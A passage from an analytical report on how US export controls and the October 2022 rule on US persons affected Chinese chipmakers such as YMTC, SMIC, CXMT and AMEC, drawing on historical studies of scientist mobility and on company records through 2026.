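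The two results probably differ because university jobs and journal pages for mathematicians are limited, while a chemical company that finds a profitable product can open another laboratory. China's chip industry has been expanding with a great deal of state money, so an extra expert there is probably more like a refugee chemist in 1935 than a Soviet mathematician in 1992. The Soviet émigrés may also have brought benefits that a count of papers over a few years would miss. Their students, for instance, had more productive careers than other students at the same universities.

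For decades, Soviet authorities isolated mathematicians by opening their letters from abroad and requiring special permission to publish in foreign journals. Soviet and American mathematicians developed very different strengths. In the late 1980s, Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, but only 0.06 in statistics. Despite their isolation, they led the world in some fields, but they were much weaker in computer science, where research needed expensive equipment, as it does in chipmaking.

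### Grants and the temptation to work for hostile states

The science centre in Moscow paid former weapons scientists to stay, but the clearest evidence on grants comes from a programme for scientists in general. Shortly after the Soviet collapse, the financier George Soros funded grants for more than 28,000 scientists. Many of the grants were worth $500, a large sum in Russia at the time. Scientists could qualify if they had published three papers in leading journals. In *Saving Soviet Science*, Ina Ganguli (2017) compared people just above this threshold with people just below it, who were otherwise much alike. The grants more than doubled the publications of scientists near the threshold and led more of them to stay in science, and the effects lasted for years.

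Ganguli measured whether scientists stayed in science, whereas Western governments worried that they would help foreign weapons programmes. A physicist might have left science to open a shop, or stayed and still advised a foreign missile programme. Many weapons scientists could not publish their work, so they would not have met the publication threshold.

Deborah Yarsike Ball and Theodore Gerber surveyed 602 Russian physicists, chemists and biologists for *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005). About 20% said they would consider working in a country such as North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq. Scientists who had received Western grants were less likely to say so.

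Saying in a survey that one would consider a job requires no commitment, and far fewer than one in five Russian scientists went to such countries. Some may also have hidden their interest from an interviewer. The comparison between scientists with and without grants is weaker than Ganguli's because nobody assigned the grants at random. A scientist with friends in Western laboratories would have found it easier to win a Western grant and would have had less reason to consider working in North Korea. The survey still supports paying scientists to stay, but it probably overstates the effect of the grants.

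### Boycotts and the China Initiative

After the First World War, scientists from the Allied countries shut their German and Austrian colleagues out of conferences and international associations. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger, 2018) uses journal articles and citations to study the combined effects of the war and the boycott. It compares scientists in fields where the best research had come from abroad with those in fields where it had come from their own side. Scientists who had depended on foreign research published fewer papers in top journals, produced less work that led to Nobel Prize nominations, and introduced fewer new terms that later appeared in patents.

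Productivity fell most among scientists who had relied on the very best foreign work. It fell twice as much when they lost access to the top 1% of research as when they lost access to the top 3%. The study's main problem is that the war also killed scientists, diverted laboratories to military work and delayed the delivery of journals. Comparing fields removes some of these effects, because every field suffered from the war, but it cannot show how much harm the boycott would have done in peacetime.

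The United States came closer to a peacetime test in November 2018, when the Justice Department launched the China Initiative. Its declared targets were trade-secret theft, hacking, economic espionage and covert influence. Prosecutors also charged academics with deceiving American funding agencies about Chinese posts or money. Several of these cases collapsed. In January 2022, prosecutors dropped all charges against Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The department ended the programme the next month and acknowledged that it had created a perception of bias.

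American scientists could still lawfully write papers with Chinese colleagues under the China Initiative, so it was not a work restriction. The danger was that they might fill in a form wrongly, or that an investigator might think they had. Any drop in lawful collaboration is therefore a sign of how much fear discouraged work that the law allowed, though new university rules and cautious funders also made joint work harder.

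Philippe Aghion and colleagues (2023), in *Does Chinese Research Hinge on US Coauthors?*, used a large database of publications to compare Chinese researchers who had worked with Americans before the China Initiative with other Chinese researchers. The average quality of the first group's papers and co-authors fell. The most productive researchers and those in fields that Americans dominated lost most. Those who had worked with Americans found new partners outside the United States, whose work was less influential, and shifted towards more basic research. The pandemic began little more than a year after the initiative and may have hurt partnerships with Americans more than others, which would make the initiative look more harmful than it was.

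Ruixue Jia and colleagues studied the effects of investigations by the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research. After the investigations began, US life scientists who had worked with colleagues in China became less productive than those whose foreign collaborators were in other countries. The comparison is a good one because both groups collaborated internationally, but the study covers only the life sciences.

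Yu Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Caught in the Crossfire*, asked 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities how they felt. The survey ran from December 2021 to March 2022, around the time the initiative ended. The respondents reported a good deal of fear:

- 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers
- 65% worried about collaborating with China
- 61% had thought about leaving the United States
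- 45% of those who had won federal grants now wanted to avoid applying for them

Avoiding federal grants is a harmful form of over-compliance, since the government was losing the applicants it would most like to fund. People who were already worried may have been more likely to answer, so the true shares could be lower. Scientists who think about leaving also may not leave, although Xie and colleagues found in publication records that more scientists of Chinese descent left American institutions after the initiative began.

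Scientific ties were already weakening before the chip rule of October 2022. *Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024) cites research showing that the share of papers written jointly by Americans and Chinese had fallen since 2018. It also cites evidence that, starting in 2016, Chinese scientists became less likely to cite American papers relative to British ones. Anyone who compares contact before and after the rule without accounting for these trends will blame the rule for a decline that began years earlier.

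### The Entity List and Chinese patents

Cao, de Nicola and colleagues at the World Bank Group studied a control closer to the chip industry. They examined what happened to Chinese companies after the United States put them on the Entity List. From a database of about 28,000 Chinese firms that patented regularly, they picked out those added to the list between 2013 and 2019 and matched each with an unlisted firm in the same sector that had a similar patent record.

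Listing reduced a firm's patent applications by 9.9%. The fall was 14.0% when the economists gave more weight to frequently cited patents. The whole decline came from firms that had worked with American inventors before being listed. Firms without American partners, if anything, patented more. The decline was smaller for the biggest innovators in each industry and for firms in sectors where China was already close to the technological frontier.

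The Entity List does not forbid Americans to work for the firms on it. Still, losses were concentrated among firms with American partners, which suggests, but does not prove, that people were an important part of what listed firms lost. A firm that invents with Americans probably also buys more American equipment and software, so losing those supplies could explain some of the same decline. The economists found that listed firms collaborated less with Americans, but they could not observe whether a particular invention had stopped for lack of a colleague or lack of equipment.

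Listed Chinese firms as a whole worked more with inventors from richer parts of Asia, such as Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, while those that had worked with Americans turned to partners in Europe. Other Chinese firms began to patent more if the affected industries used inventions from their fields, perhaps because demand for home-grown technology had risen. Those that depended on the affected industries patented less. American firms did no better or worse on average, but those with Chinese partners also patented less.

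Patent counts can mislead in both directions. A listed company that has lost its foreign customers has less reason to file patents abroad, and it may prefer to keep a new process secret from the U.S. government. Its patent count could therefore fall even while its engineers are improving.

Research spending may give the opposite impression. The United States added Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, to the list in May 2019. Huawei's research budget grew from about 102 billion yuan in 2018 to about 162 billion in 2022. Part of that growth would have happened anyway, because the budget had been rising quickly for years. But a company that has to redesign parts it used to buy will spend more on research, and much of the money will go on regaining capabilities it already had. A study of spending can therefore find that controls stimulated innovation at the same firms where a study of patents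 finds a loss. Output such as working chips is a better measure of a rival's capability than spending or patents.

### Data that could isolate the October 2022 rule

None of these studies measures the effect of the October 2022 rule on U.S. persons. Cao and colleagues' main estimate covers firms listed no later than 2019, which lost access to American items as well as people.

The best comparison would be between engineers of different nationalities in the same fab. American and Taiwanese engineers at a Chinese memory-chip maker faced the same shortage of machines after October 2022, but only the Americans needed a US licence to service equipment. In an invented example, 10 of every 100 engineers in each group leave in the year before the licence rule. The next year, 70 of every 100 Americans and 25 of every 100 Taiwanese leave. Departures per 100 engineers rise by 60 among the Americans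 and 15 among the Taiwanese, so the rule explains about 45 departures per 100 Americans. This estimate would be too low if the rule also frightened some Taiwanese engineers into leaving.

Researchers would need staff lists showing each person's citizenship or green-card status, job and leaving date. Job titles would help them measure over-compliance, because BIS excluded clerical work from the rule within weeks. If American clerical staff left as often as American service engineers, fear or company policy must have mattered more than the rule's final wording. Profiles on career websites usually give employers and dates but seldom citizenship, and Chinese chip companies have good reasons not to publish the missing details.

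To estimate how much delay the departures caused, researchers would also need each production line's monthly yield and the delivery dates of its machines. Even perfect records might give an uncertain answer, because China may have only a handful of advanced lines. A useful second-best would be to ask engineers who left which tasks only they could do and who took them over.

### What carries over to a state that restricts its own citizens

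Michigan's engineers and America's Chinese-born professors had little in common, yet both gave up things the law had not clearly forbidden. Fear of the law would probably affect Americans at Chinese fabs in the same way. They risk prison rather than a lawsuit, and usually have family, property or a pension in the United States, which could prosecute them. A rule restricting where they may work is therefore likely to remove more people than its text requires, especially at first.

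The October 2022 rule should have a much larger effect on the people it covers than the 8.1% drop in job changes estimated for non-competes. Non-competes usually last one or two years, and a new employer can sometimes buy a person out of one. Marx and Fleming mention that Nortel, a Canadian telecoms company, paid Motorola $11 million to release an executive. The rule has no expiry date, and China cannot buy anyone out of it. Its effect on China could still be small, because Chinese companies can hire Taiwanese, Korean or Japanese engineers whom the rule does not cover.

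The German dismissals are a poor guide to how much a chip company loses when its American staff leave. The German universities lost scientists they had trained, who would have taught there for decades, while the government was making it hard to attract good replacements. Americans were a small part of the workforce in Chinese fabs, and China produces many new engineers every year. Of the effects seen in Germany, the slow damage to training is the most likely to recur, but only where a departing American was the main teacher of some skill.

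The 31% figure for the émigré chemists does not measure what a rival loses when experts go home. The chemists helped by attracting newcomers to their fields, and those newcomers kept their knowledge after the émigrés retired. As with the German rocket engineers in the Soviet Union, a work restriction should harm a rival more when it stops experts from arriving than when it recalls them after years of teaching.

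Paying people to stay works best when they are poor, as Russian scientists were in 1993. A few hundred dollars would make no difference to a well-paid chip engineer, though a good job offer at home might. The survey of scientists of Chinese descent suggests a cheaper way to keep people, which is to avoid treating a whole community as suspects. Chinese-American engineers who feel unwelcome in the United States may move to China before any rule applies to their work, and some would give up a green card to do so.

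The collaboration studies are least useful for understanding safety-relevant ties. They show that political pressure reduces joint research and that both countries lose by it, but a joint paper on battery chemistry does little to prevent an accident. The number of joint papers also doesn't show whether the two countries' safety experts are still talking, since either could change without the other.

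## Company records: Chinese chipmakers after October 2022

Chinese chip companies do not publish the citizenship of their engineers, so outsiders cannot count every American who left after October 2022. Listed companies report changes in their directors and senior staff, and journalists found people willing to talk at some unlisted ones. Sales figures and stock-market filings show how the companies did over the next four years. It is much harder to determine how the departures affected those results, because the United States restricted machines and people in the same week.

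### Americans at Chinese chip companies in 2022

At least 43 senior executives at 16 listed Chinese chip companies were US citizens when the rule came out. The Wall Street Journal counted them from company disclosures and websites, and Jeong reported the result in *What about US export controls*. Most were chief executives, vice-presidents or similar, and most had spent years at American chipmakers or toolmakers. Some had come under the Thousand Talents Plan, which the Chinese government started in 2008 to attract experts from abroad.

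The rule posed little risk to some of the 43 executives. GigaDevice's vice-chairman held a US passport, but the company designs memory chips and has other companies make them. The rule does not cover sites that only design chips. But the count includes only executives, and engineers hold much of the tacit knowledge in a fab. The toolmaker AMEC had six US citizens among its executives and key researchers, and reportedly many more among its engineers.

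*The US Talents Sanctions* (2022), a commentary from RSIS, a research school in Singapore, cited a forecast that China would be short of about 250,000 chip specialists that year. Losing a few dozen or even a few hundred Americans would barely change that shortage, so the loss could matter only if they knew things their colleagues did not.

### The withdrawals of October 2022

Foreign suppliers reacted first. Lam Research stopped supplying its Chinese customers on 10 October, three days after the rule's release. An investor confirmed that the Lam engineers stationed with those customers had all left China, according to Sixth Tone's *The Sweeping Impact of New U.S. Semiconductor Restrictions*, a republished article from the Chinese business magazine Caixin.

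In the same week, Applied Materials and KLA began or prepared to pull staff out of Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), which makes NAND flash in Wuhan and is China's largest memory-chip company. Toolmakers' staff often help customers fine-tune their processes, so YMTC was losing expertise as well as repairs. The US government had also just put YMTC on its "unverified list", which restricts purchases of American technology. TTNews' *US Chip Suppliers Pull Back From China's Yangtze Memory* reported that it was unclear which measure had made the suppliers leave.

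ASML, the Dutch company that makes lithography machines, told its US employees by email not to service, ship to or support "any customers in China" until it had worked out which fabs the rule covered. TechCentral printed the email, which began circulating on 12 October, and ASML confirmed it was real. A week later BNN Bloomberg (2022) reported that ASML expected the US measures to affect about 5% of its order backlog, and that it could still ship older machines from Europe.

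Naura, China's largest maker of chip equipment, acted in mid-October, but accounts of what it did conflict. Pan's *Tech war* cites one source briefed on an internal notice ordering American engineers to stop all research and development at once. According to Mezha.Media, a Naura spokesman said American staff had only paused work with customers the company thought the rule covered, and were continuing their other tasks. Both accounts could be true if Naura softened its first order.

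On 24 October, Reuters' *China's YMTC asks core U.S. employees to leave* (2022) relayed a Financial Times report that YMTC had asked Americans in core technical posts to leave. Several had already left, but it was unclear how many more would follow. Fox Business' headline, *Chinese chip maker fires all American workers*, is much broader than its article, which mentions only core technical staff. A person close to YMTC told the Financial Times that resigning was also "the right move for employees' personal risk".

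Another state-backed chipmaker, in Shanghai, was negotiating the exit of several Americans who would not give up their passports. Fudzilla reports that the chipmaker had told its American staff to work from home and had withdrawn a job offer to another American.

### Why Simon Yang stepped down before the rule

Simon Yang, YMTC's best-known American, had led the company since its founding in 2016. He held a US passport and had worked at Intel and GlobalFoundries for more than a decade. Fudzilla's *YMTC boss steps down* (2022) cites Chinese media reports that he stepped down as CEO at a board meeting on 28 September 2022, nine days before BIS released the rule. According to South China Morning Post's *China's top memory chip maker YMTC replaces CEO*, he stayed on as deputy chairman, and Chen Nanxiang, an industry veteran from another Chinese chip company, replaced him.

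Early reports that YMTC had replaced its CEO, Simon Yang, including Han and Lin's *YMTC CEO Simon Yang replaced due to 'personal reasons'*, gave no political motive. Jeong's *US Export Controls Leave No Choice* relays later reports that American pressure had pushed him out. Pressure is the likelier explanation, since Washington was openly considering sanctions on YMTC and members of Congress were angry that Apple might buy its chips.

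Yang probably resigned because of the general threat of sanctions, not because he knew in advance about the rule limiting Americans' work. Sixth Tone reported that Chinese companies had expected tighter export controls but were surprised by that rule. His resignation should therefore be treated as an effect of US pressure on YMTC as a whole, and a count of people who left because of the October rule should exclude him.

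YMTC may have lost some of his attention in 2022, but he stayed in the Chinese chip industry. Liang and Li reported in *RongSemi denies fab halt as YMTC Veteran takes key role* that he became head of the technical expert committee at RongSemi, a chipmaker in Ningbo, in September 2025.

### What happened to AMEC's Americans

AMEC is the best-documented case because it is listed in Shanghai and discloses the nationalities of its directors and executives. It makes machines for etching wafers and depositing thin films. Gerald Yin founded it in 2004 with 15 engineers from Silicon Valley, after working for two decades at companies including Intel, Lam Research and Applied Materials.

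In late October 2022, AMEC announced on social media, not through the stock exchange, that it was operating normally. South China Morning Post's *China chip tool firm AMEC says its business is ‘operating as normal’* also reports that Yin and Du Zhiyou, another American executive, had sold shares worth 88.4 million yuan ($12.3 million) between mid-August and the end of September. AMEC denied that they had known the restrictions were coming. The sales were part of a plan that began in late July and included executives who were not American, which supports the denial.

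Three AMEC directors resigned in 2023. Du and Huang Qing, both naturalised US citizens, gave personal reasons. The third, Fan Xiaoning, was Chinese, so nationality may not explain all three resignations. Zhang reports in *Tech war* that Huang gave up every position at the company, while Du remained deputy general manager and a core technical employee.

In 2024 two more Americans, Ni Tuqiang and Yang Wei, gave up their status as core technical personnel. That cut AMEC's core group from nine people to seven, according to Shen, in *China’s top chip equipment maker sees two US executives step aside*. Ni also stopped being a vice-president. Both remained employees, and AMEC told investors it expected no significant harm to its research. The US Defense Department had listed AMEC as a Chinese military company that January (it removed the company in December), so the two may have been reacting to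 more than the 2022 rule.

Yin gave up his US citizenship. AMEC's annual report for 2022 listed him as a US citizen, and its report for 2024, published in April 2025, listed him as Chinese. According to Caixin's *From Silicon Valley to Shanghai* (2026), he said in a filing on 8 January 2026 that he would sell about 7% of his stake to pay taxes connected with the change.

Of the five Americans in these filings, only Huang left the company. The other four changed their title, board seat or citizenship. A person who gives up a title can still teach colleagues and solve problems, so newspaper readers could easily have overestimated China's losses. The rule may even have weakened American influence over Yin, an important expert. As a Chinese citizen living in China, he is no longer a U.S. person, though U.S. controls on American technology still apply to him.

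### Did companies give up more than the rule required?

Most of the reported withdrawals happened before BIS clarified, on 28 October 2022, that the rule was limited to authorising, delivering and servicing. This timing makes the clarification a good test of over-compliance.

| Company | Reported step before 28 October | What the clarified rule required |
|---|---|---|
| YMTC | Asked Americans in core technical posts to leave | A licence to approve, deliver or service equipment, but not for every technical job |
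| Naura | Stopped Americans' research and development, or paused their work with some customers | A licence for supplying and servicing advanced fabs, but probably not for designing machines in its own laboratories |
| ASML | Stopped US staff from serving any customer in China | A licence for work with advanced fabs, and for delivering the most sensitive machines |
| Lam Research, Applied Materials and KLA | Withdrew staff from YMTC | Unclear, because separate controls applied to their American machines |
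| Shanghai chipmaker | Sent all American staff home and withdrew a job offer | Depends on the jobs |

ASML is the clearest example of over-compliance. It stopped work at old fabs as well as advanced ones, and described this as a precaution while it studied the rule. YMTC is harder to judge. It already made 128-layer chips, so the rule applied to its advanced buildings, where senior engineers would often have had to approve or repair equipment. But its request covered every American in a core technical post, so it almost certainly included some people whose work BIS later said was lawful.

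These companies had good reasons to be careful, because the original rule referred broadly to support for developing or producing chips, and misreading it could have sent an employee to prison. Whether they reversed course after 28 October would therefore be better evidence of fear than what they did in the first three weeks. YMTC could have invited some engineers back, but as a private company it had no duty to publish staff numbers. The withdrawn job offer in Shanghai suggests a lasting effect on hiring, since a manager who can hire a Taiwanese or Chinese engineer has little reason to risk hiring an American.

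AMEC made its changes after the clarification, but they only partly follow from it. A director who votes on sales to an advanced fab might be authorising deliveries, so an American had a sound legal reason to leave the board. Giving up core technical status offers much less protection, because BIS looks at what people do, not their titles. The status mostly affects how visible someone is in company filings. Ni and Yang Wei may have wanted less attention, or may have moved to other work.

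### Where the companies stood in 2022 and 2026

BIS had set its thresholds at about the level of the most advanced chips that Chinese companies could mass-produce in 2022. Chinese investors feared that the largest chipmakers would be unable to advance past that level. Besides YMTC, these chipmakers were ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), which makes DRAM, and Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), which makes logic chips for other companies.

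| Company | Position in October 2022 | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| YMTC | 128-layer NAND in mass production, 232-layer product announced | 267-layer NAND in mass production, 14% of world NAND shipments in the second quarter of 2026 |
| CXMT | 19-nanometre DRAM, with 17-nanometre in development | 9% of world DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026, up from 5% a year earlier |
| SMIC | 14-nanometre logic in mass production, 7-nanometre in development | 7-nanometre phone chip in 2023, second in the world among companies that only make chips for others, by 2025 sales |
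| Chinese toolmakers | Unable to equip a complete advanced line | About 35% of tools installed in China's fabs in 2025, up from about 25% in 2024 |

YMTC passed Kioxia, Micron and SanDisk to become the third-largest NAND maker by shipments, behind Samsung and SK Hynix, according to China Daily's *Memory chipmaker passes IPO coaching review*. Its lead over fourth-placed Kioxia was tiny, since both companies' shares round to 14%. YMTC ranks lower by revenue because it sells mostly to makers of consumer devices and less to data centres, which pay more. Its parent company, CCSH, applied in August 2026 to raise 33 billion yuan ($4.9 billion) on the Shanghai stock exchange. Caixin reports that YMTC's first two production phases can make about 160,000 wafers a month and are running at full capacity. A third, due to start by the end of 2026, would add 100,000.

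CXMT raised 66.6 billion yuan in July 2026, more than twice what it had first sought. Its share of DRAM revenue reached 10% in the second quarter (TechNode, *ChangXin Memory reaches 10% of global DRAM market in Q2*, 2026) before falling to 9%. The market research company Counterpoint expects CXMT to lose more share if its Korean rivals sell more of the latest high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory used beside AI chips.

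SMIC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $3.19 billion, up 33.9% from a year earlier. Its fabs ran at 97.3% of capacity, according to 凤凰网's *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (2026). Customers in China provided 90.8% of sales. In *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, Ma (2026) attributes the quarter's unexpected growth to AI-related products such as specialty memory and controller chips. Most such chips do not need the most advanced processes, so SMIC can grow fast without advancing at the leading edge.

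High utilisation is also weak evidence that a fab has kept its skill, because it measures how many wafers the fab processes, not what share of the resulting chips work. A fab that lost its best process engineers could still run at full capacity but discard more of its chips.

Chinese toolmakers still have small shares of the world market. *Inside Beijing’s Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On* (2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gives these shares for 2025:

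- 12.6% for machines that polish wafers flat
- 10.2% for etching and cleaning
- 9.8% for deposition
- 0.2% for lithography

Chinese toolmakers do better at home, where their machines make up 35% of the equipment installed in chip factories, according to Wang (2026), in *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs*. But they account for only about 23% of Chinese companies' spending on equipment, according to 이 (2026), in *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'*. If both figures describe the same year's machines, the average Chinese tool cost a little over half as much as the average foreign one. Chinese toolmakers are probably replacing the cheaper and simpler foreign machines first and charging less for comparable ones.

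### Machines, sanctions and a memory boom

The worst forecasts did not come true. TrendForce's *If U.S. Intensifies Sanctions, Yangtze Memory's Efforts at Tech Catch Up* (2022) warned that limits on talent and equipment might keep YMTC from making chips with more than 128 layers, which would undo its progress. RSIS thought the limits on Americans might cripple the Chinese industry in the short run. YMTC went well beyond 128 layers, and the industry grew. But the sales figures don't show whether losing its American staff held YMTC back. If they had stayed, it might have had 20% of the market instead of 14%, or it might still have had 14%.

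Other events could have caused damage that looks like the effect of losing staff. Late in 2022 the United States put YMTC on the Entity List, on top of the ban on advanced equipment. Apple dropped its plan to use YMTC's chips, and world memory sales fell by about 10% that year. TechPowerUp reported that YMTC then laid off about 10% of its staff, whom it had classed as underperforming. YMTC would therefore probably have had a slow 2023 even if every American had stayed.

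Other factors helped the chipmakers and could have hidden a loss of skill. SMIC made its 7-nanometre chip for Huawei's Mate 60 phone with the help of American machines it had bought before the ban, according to Fortune (2024). Chinese companies also received state money, with AMEC alone reporting more than $50 million in government subsidies for 2021. According to China Leadership Monitor, the future effect of the controls depends on changing how Washington grants licences as well as on revising the rules, so even the equipment restrictions were not a complete ban.

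The memory boom makes recent results especially hard to interpret. CCSH's revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was about 47 billion yuan, roughly three times its quarterly average in 2025. China Daily gave just over 20 billion for YMTC, but the company's prospectus is the better source. *CXMT 이어 中 YMTC도 IPO 본격화⋯6.8조원 조달 추진* (황, 2026) puts YMTC's average selling price at 173% above its 2025 average, or about 2.7 times as high. Dividing the roughly threefold rise in revenue by the rise in price leaves growth of only about 9% from selling more or better products. YMTC's gross margin rose from 35.3% to 76.8%, and at such prices even a fab with poor yields can be very profitable.

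CXMT's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 613% higher than a year earlier, while revenue in the whole DRAM market grew by 369%. *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장* (박, 2026) reports that worldwide memory shipments rose by only about 4%, so the growth came mainly from higher prices. CXMT gained market share, but far less than its revenue growth alone would suggest.

The people rule also left a gap that equipment controls had to fill. Fortune reported in March 2024 that Dutch and Japanese engineers could still service many machines in China, to the annoyance of American competitors. The next month, according to Fortune (2024), US officials were preparing to visit the Netherlands to ask the Dutch government to stop companies from servicing sensitive machines they had already sold to Chinese customers. This suggests that withdrawing Americans had not been enough to stop these machines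 from working.

A few changes can be attributed more confidently to the rule on US persons, because equipment controls apply regardless of an engineer's citizenship. A ban on American etching machines gives a Shanghai company no reason to withdraw a job offer from an American, and it gives ASML no reason to send a Dutch engineer instead of an American one. The rule clearly changed who did the work, but the evidence that it changed how well the work went is much weaker.

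### The case for a delay

YMTC offers the best evidence for a delay, because its American employees seem to have had skills that were hard to replace. In Jeong's article on the resignations, a senior YMTC engineer said that some of them had provided breakthroughs in flash production. TrendForce also said Americans had played a key role in YMTC's technical progress. They may have held a large share of the critical know-how, and YMTC asked most or all of them to leave within weeks.

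YMTC's technical progress seems to have slowed after 2022. It could make 32-layer chips in 2018 and announced a product with an estimated 232 layers in 2022, an increase of about 50 layers a year. By August 2026 it was mass-producing 267-layer chips, an increase of about 9 layers a year since 2022. International competitors were already moving towards 300 layers or more in 2022, while YMTC was still developing chips above 300 layers in 2026.

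Losing people probably had a smaller effect than the slowdown suggests. A company that is catching up can follow a path its rivals have tested, and it usually slows down as it gets close to them. Layer counts are also a poor measure of a chip's cost or reliability. Most importantly, the equipment ban alone could have produced the same slowdown, because each extra layer requires etching deeper holes through the stack and Lam Research had stopped supplying etching machines to China.

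Expansion depended even more on machines. In October 2022, industry participants told Caixin that YMTC would find it hard to carry out its plans to greatly increase 128-layer production because some equipment came only from American companies. Like Fab B in the earlier example, YMTC then had time to train replacements for lost experts while it waited for tools. Losing those experts could have caused a longer delay in developing new processes on machines it already had. A delay of some months is plausible there, and it would be hard to notice at the scale of the whole industry.

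### The case for faster self-reliance

The share of Chinese tools in China's fabs rose by about ten percentage points in one year. *China's YMTC targets 70% domestic chipmaking tools* (Li, 2026) reports that YMTC wants a much larger share of its tools to be domestic, although its advanced NAND still depends on foreign equipment. Chinese toolmakers have record orders extending into 2027, according to *China's chip equipment makers ride record AI orders into 2027* (Li, 2026). Hsiao (2026), in *China's chip-tool makers are winning share and paying for it in margins*, found that revenue at nine of the ten listed toolmakers grew by 13.9% to 49.1% in the first half of 2026. *China’s AMEC targets more than 100 high-end semiconductor equipment types* (TechNode, 2026) reported that AMEC plans to offer more than 100 types of high-end equipment within five years.

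US controls very likely sped up the growth of Chinese toolmakers. A fab that can buy a proven American machine has little reason to risk a batch of wafers on an untested Chinese one, and a toolmaker needs customers to learn what goes wrong with its machines in use. Once American suppliers left, Chinese toolmakers gained sales and that experience. They have gained the most in etching, cleaning and deposition, where American companies are strong. In lithography, ASML could keep selling older machines to China, and the Chinese share is still close to zero. This pattern is consistent with the controls having helped Chinese toolmakers, but it doesn't prove it, because lithography machines are also harder to build.

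Chinese chipmakers had started looking for domestic tools before October 2022. A person close to local policymakers told Caixin that YMTC and SMIC had been testing and approving domestic tools since the United States imposed sanctions on Huawei. AMEC completed its first deposition machine in November 2022, a month after the rule, so its engineers must have begun work on it much earlier. The AI boom and a worldwide shortage of chipmaking equipment later added to demand. Hsiao found that profit margins mostly did not rise with sales, which suggests that some of the growth came from low prices.

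Nearly all of this evidence concerns the replacement of machines. The people rule could have contributed by making managers worry about relying on American staff, and AMEC's own engineers may have had to learn tasks that Ni and Yang Wei once supervised. But a Chinese fab that could still buy American equipment would have been under much less pressure to switch suppliers, even if it had lost all its American employees.

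In mid-October 2022, YMTC was offering new graduates at least 15 days of annual leave and the right to buy a home in Wuhan at 40% below the market price, according to Yole Group. The company was already recruiting when the rule arrived, so the offers were not simply a response to it. New graduates would need years of practice before they could do the work of the engineers who had left. To replace those engineers sooner, a company had to hire experienced people who did not hold a US passport or green card.

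## Investigations and court cases: engineers recruited from other countries

Chinese companies were hiring experienced engineers from South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands years before the United States restricted where its own citizens could work. Most public evidence about these recruits comes from criminal trials and from people who spoke to journalists anonymously. Courts test the evidence put to them, but they try only people the police can catch. Outsiders have little means of checking the anonymous accounts, which can describe projects that no court will ever examine.

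### The lithography prototype in Shenzhen

The most advanced chips need extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which uses light of a very short wavelength to print very fine patterns. The machine makes this light by hitting molten tin with a laser 50,000 times a second, turning the tin into plasma at about 200,000 degrees Celsius. Glass absorbs the light, so the machine focuses it with mirrors. ASML is the only company that sells these machines, which cost around $250 million each, and it has never sold one to a customer in China.

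A laboratory in Shenzhen finished a prototype EUV machine in early 2025, according to Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025). It filled nearly a whole factory floor, while ASML's machine is about the size of a school bus. The prototype produced EUV light, but it had not yet made a working chip. Former ASML engineers, some of them Chinese-born and recently retired, built it by working backwards from ASML's own machines. The evidence for the main claims varies in strength:

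| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Former ASML engineers built a prototype that produces EUV light | Two anonymous people who knew the project |
| Recruits worked under false names, with matching identity cards | One person's account of a recruit, which a second person confirmed |
| Some naturalised citizens of other countries received Chinese passports and kept their foreign ones | Two other anonymous people |
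| Signing bonuses started at 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000), with help to buy a home | Government policy documents |
| The team of Lin Nan, ASML's former head of light source technology, filed eight EUV patents in 18 months | Patent filings |

The policy documents show what China offered chip experts working abroad, but not what any engineer in Shenzhen received. China officially prohibits dual citizenship and did not answer questions about the passports. If the reports are true, a second passport would make it easier for a recruit to live in China, but it would not exempt an American from the 2022 rule.

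Reuters' sources thought the prototype would have been nearly impossible without the ASML veterans, which is plausible, but the project also had hardware to copy. It salvaged parts from older ASML machines and bought others second-hand, sometimes through intermediaries who hid the buyer's identity. About 100 recent graduates disassemble and reassemble components while a camera films each desk, and they earn a bonus when they succeed. This looks like a good way to spread tacit knowledge, because the trainees practise and the film records steps that nobody would think to write down. As the trainees learn, the project would lose less if the veterans left.

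The main obstacle is the optics. The team has struggled to obtain mirrors like those of the German company Zeiss, which take months to make. Recruiting more light-source experts from ASML would not solve that problem.

The government wants working chips from the prototype by 2028, though people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. ASML built its first prototype in 2001 and took until 2019 to reach commercial chip production. Chinese engineers should need less time because they know that the method works and can study finished machines.

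Visible progress since then has been slow. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) reported that the prototype had still made no chips in August 2026. In October a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed an EUV light source that it said was 90% Chinese-made. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) put its power at 15 watts and mass production three to five years away. ASML's commercial sources produce several hundred watts. Experts interviewed for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubted that China could develop a viable EUV machine within a decade, and one suspected that the announcements were partly meant to persuade Washington that its controls were pointless. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) used ASML's history to argue that forecasts of commercial-scale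 Chinese EUV machines should start from the late 2030s. A few working chips in 2030 would be compatible with that forecast.

China has got further with immersion deep-ultraviolet machines, an older type that prints through a film of water. The Straits Times reported in July 2026 that production had begun and that deliveries to major chipmakers were planned for that year (*China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*). James puts planned output at five machines a year, compared with about 130 for ASML.

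China's drive to hire chip experts from abroad began in 2019, before the rule of October 2022, and two Chinese employees of ASML said that Huawei's recruiters had been approaching them since at least 2020. Earlier controls on goods may have prompted the drive, since the United States began pressing the Dutch to block EUV sales in 2018 and put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019.

### Why ASML cannot stop its former staff

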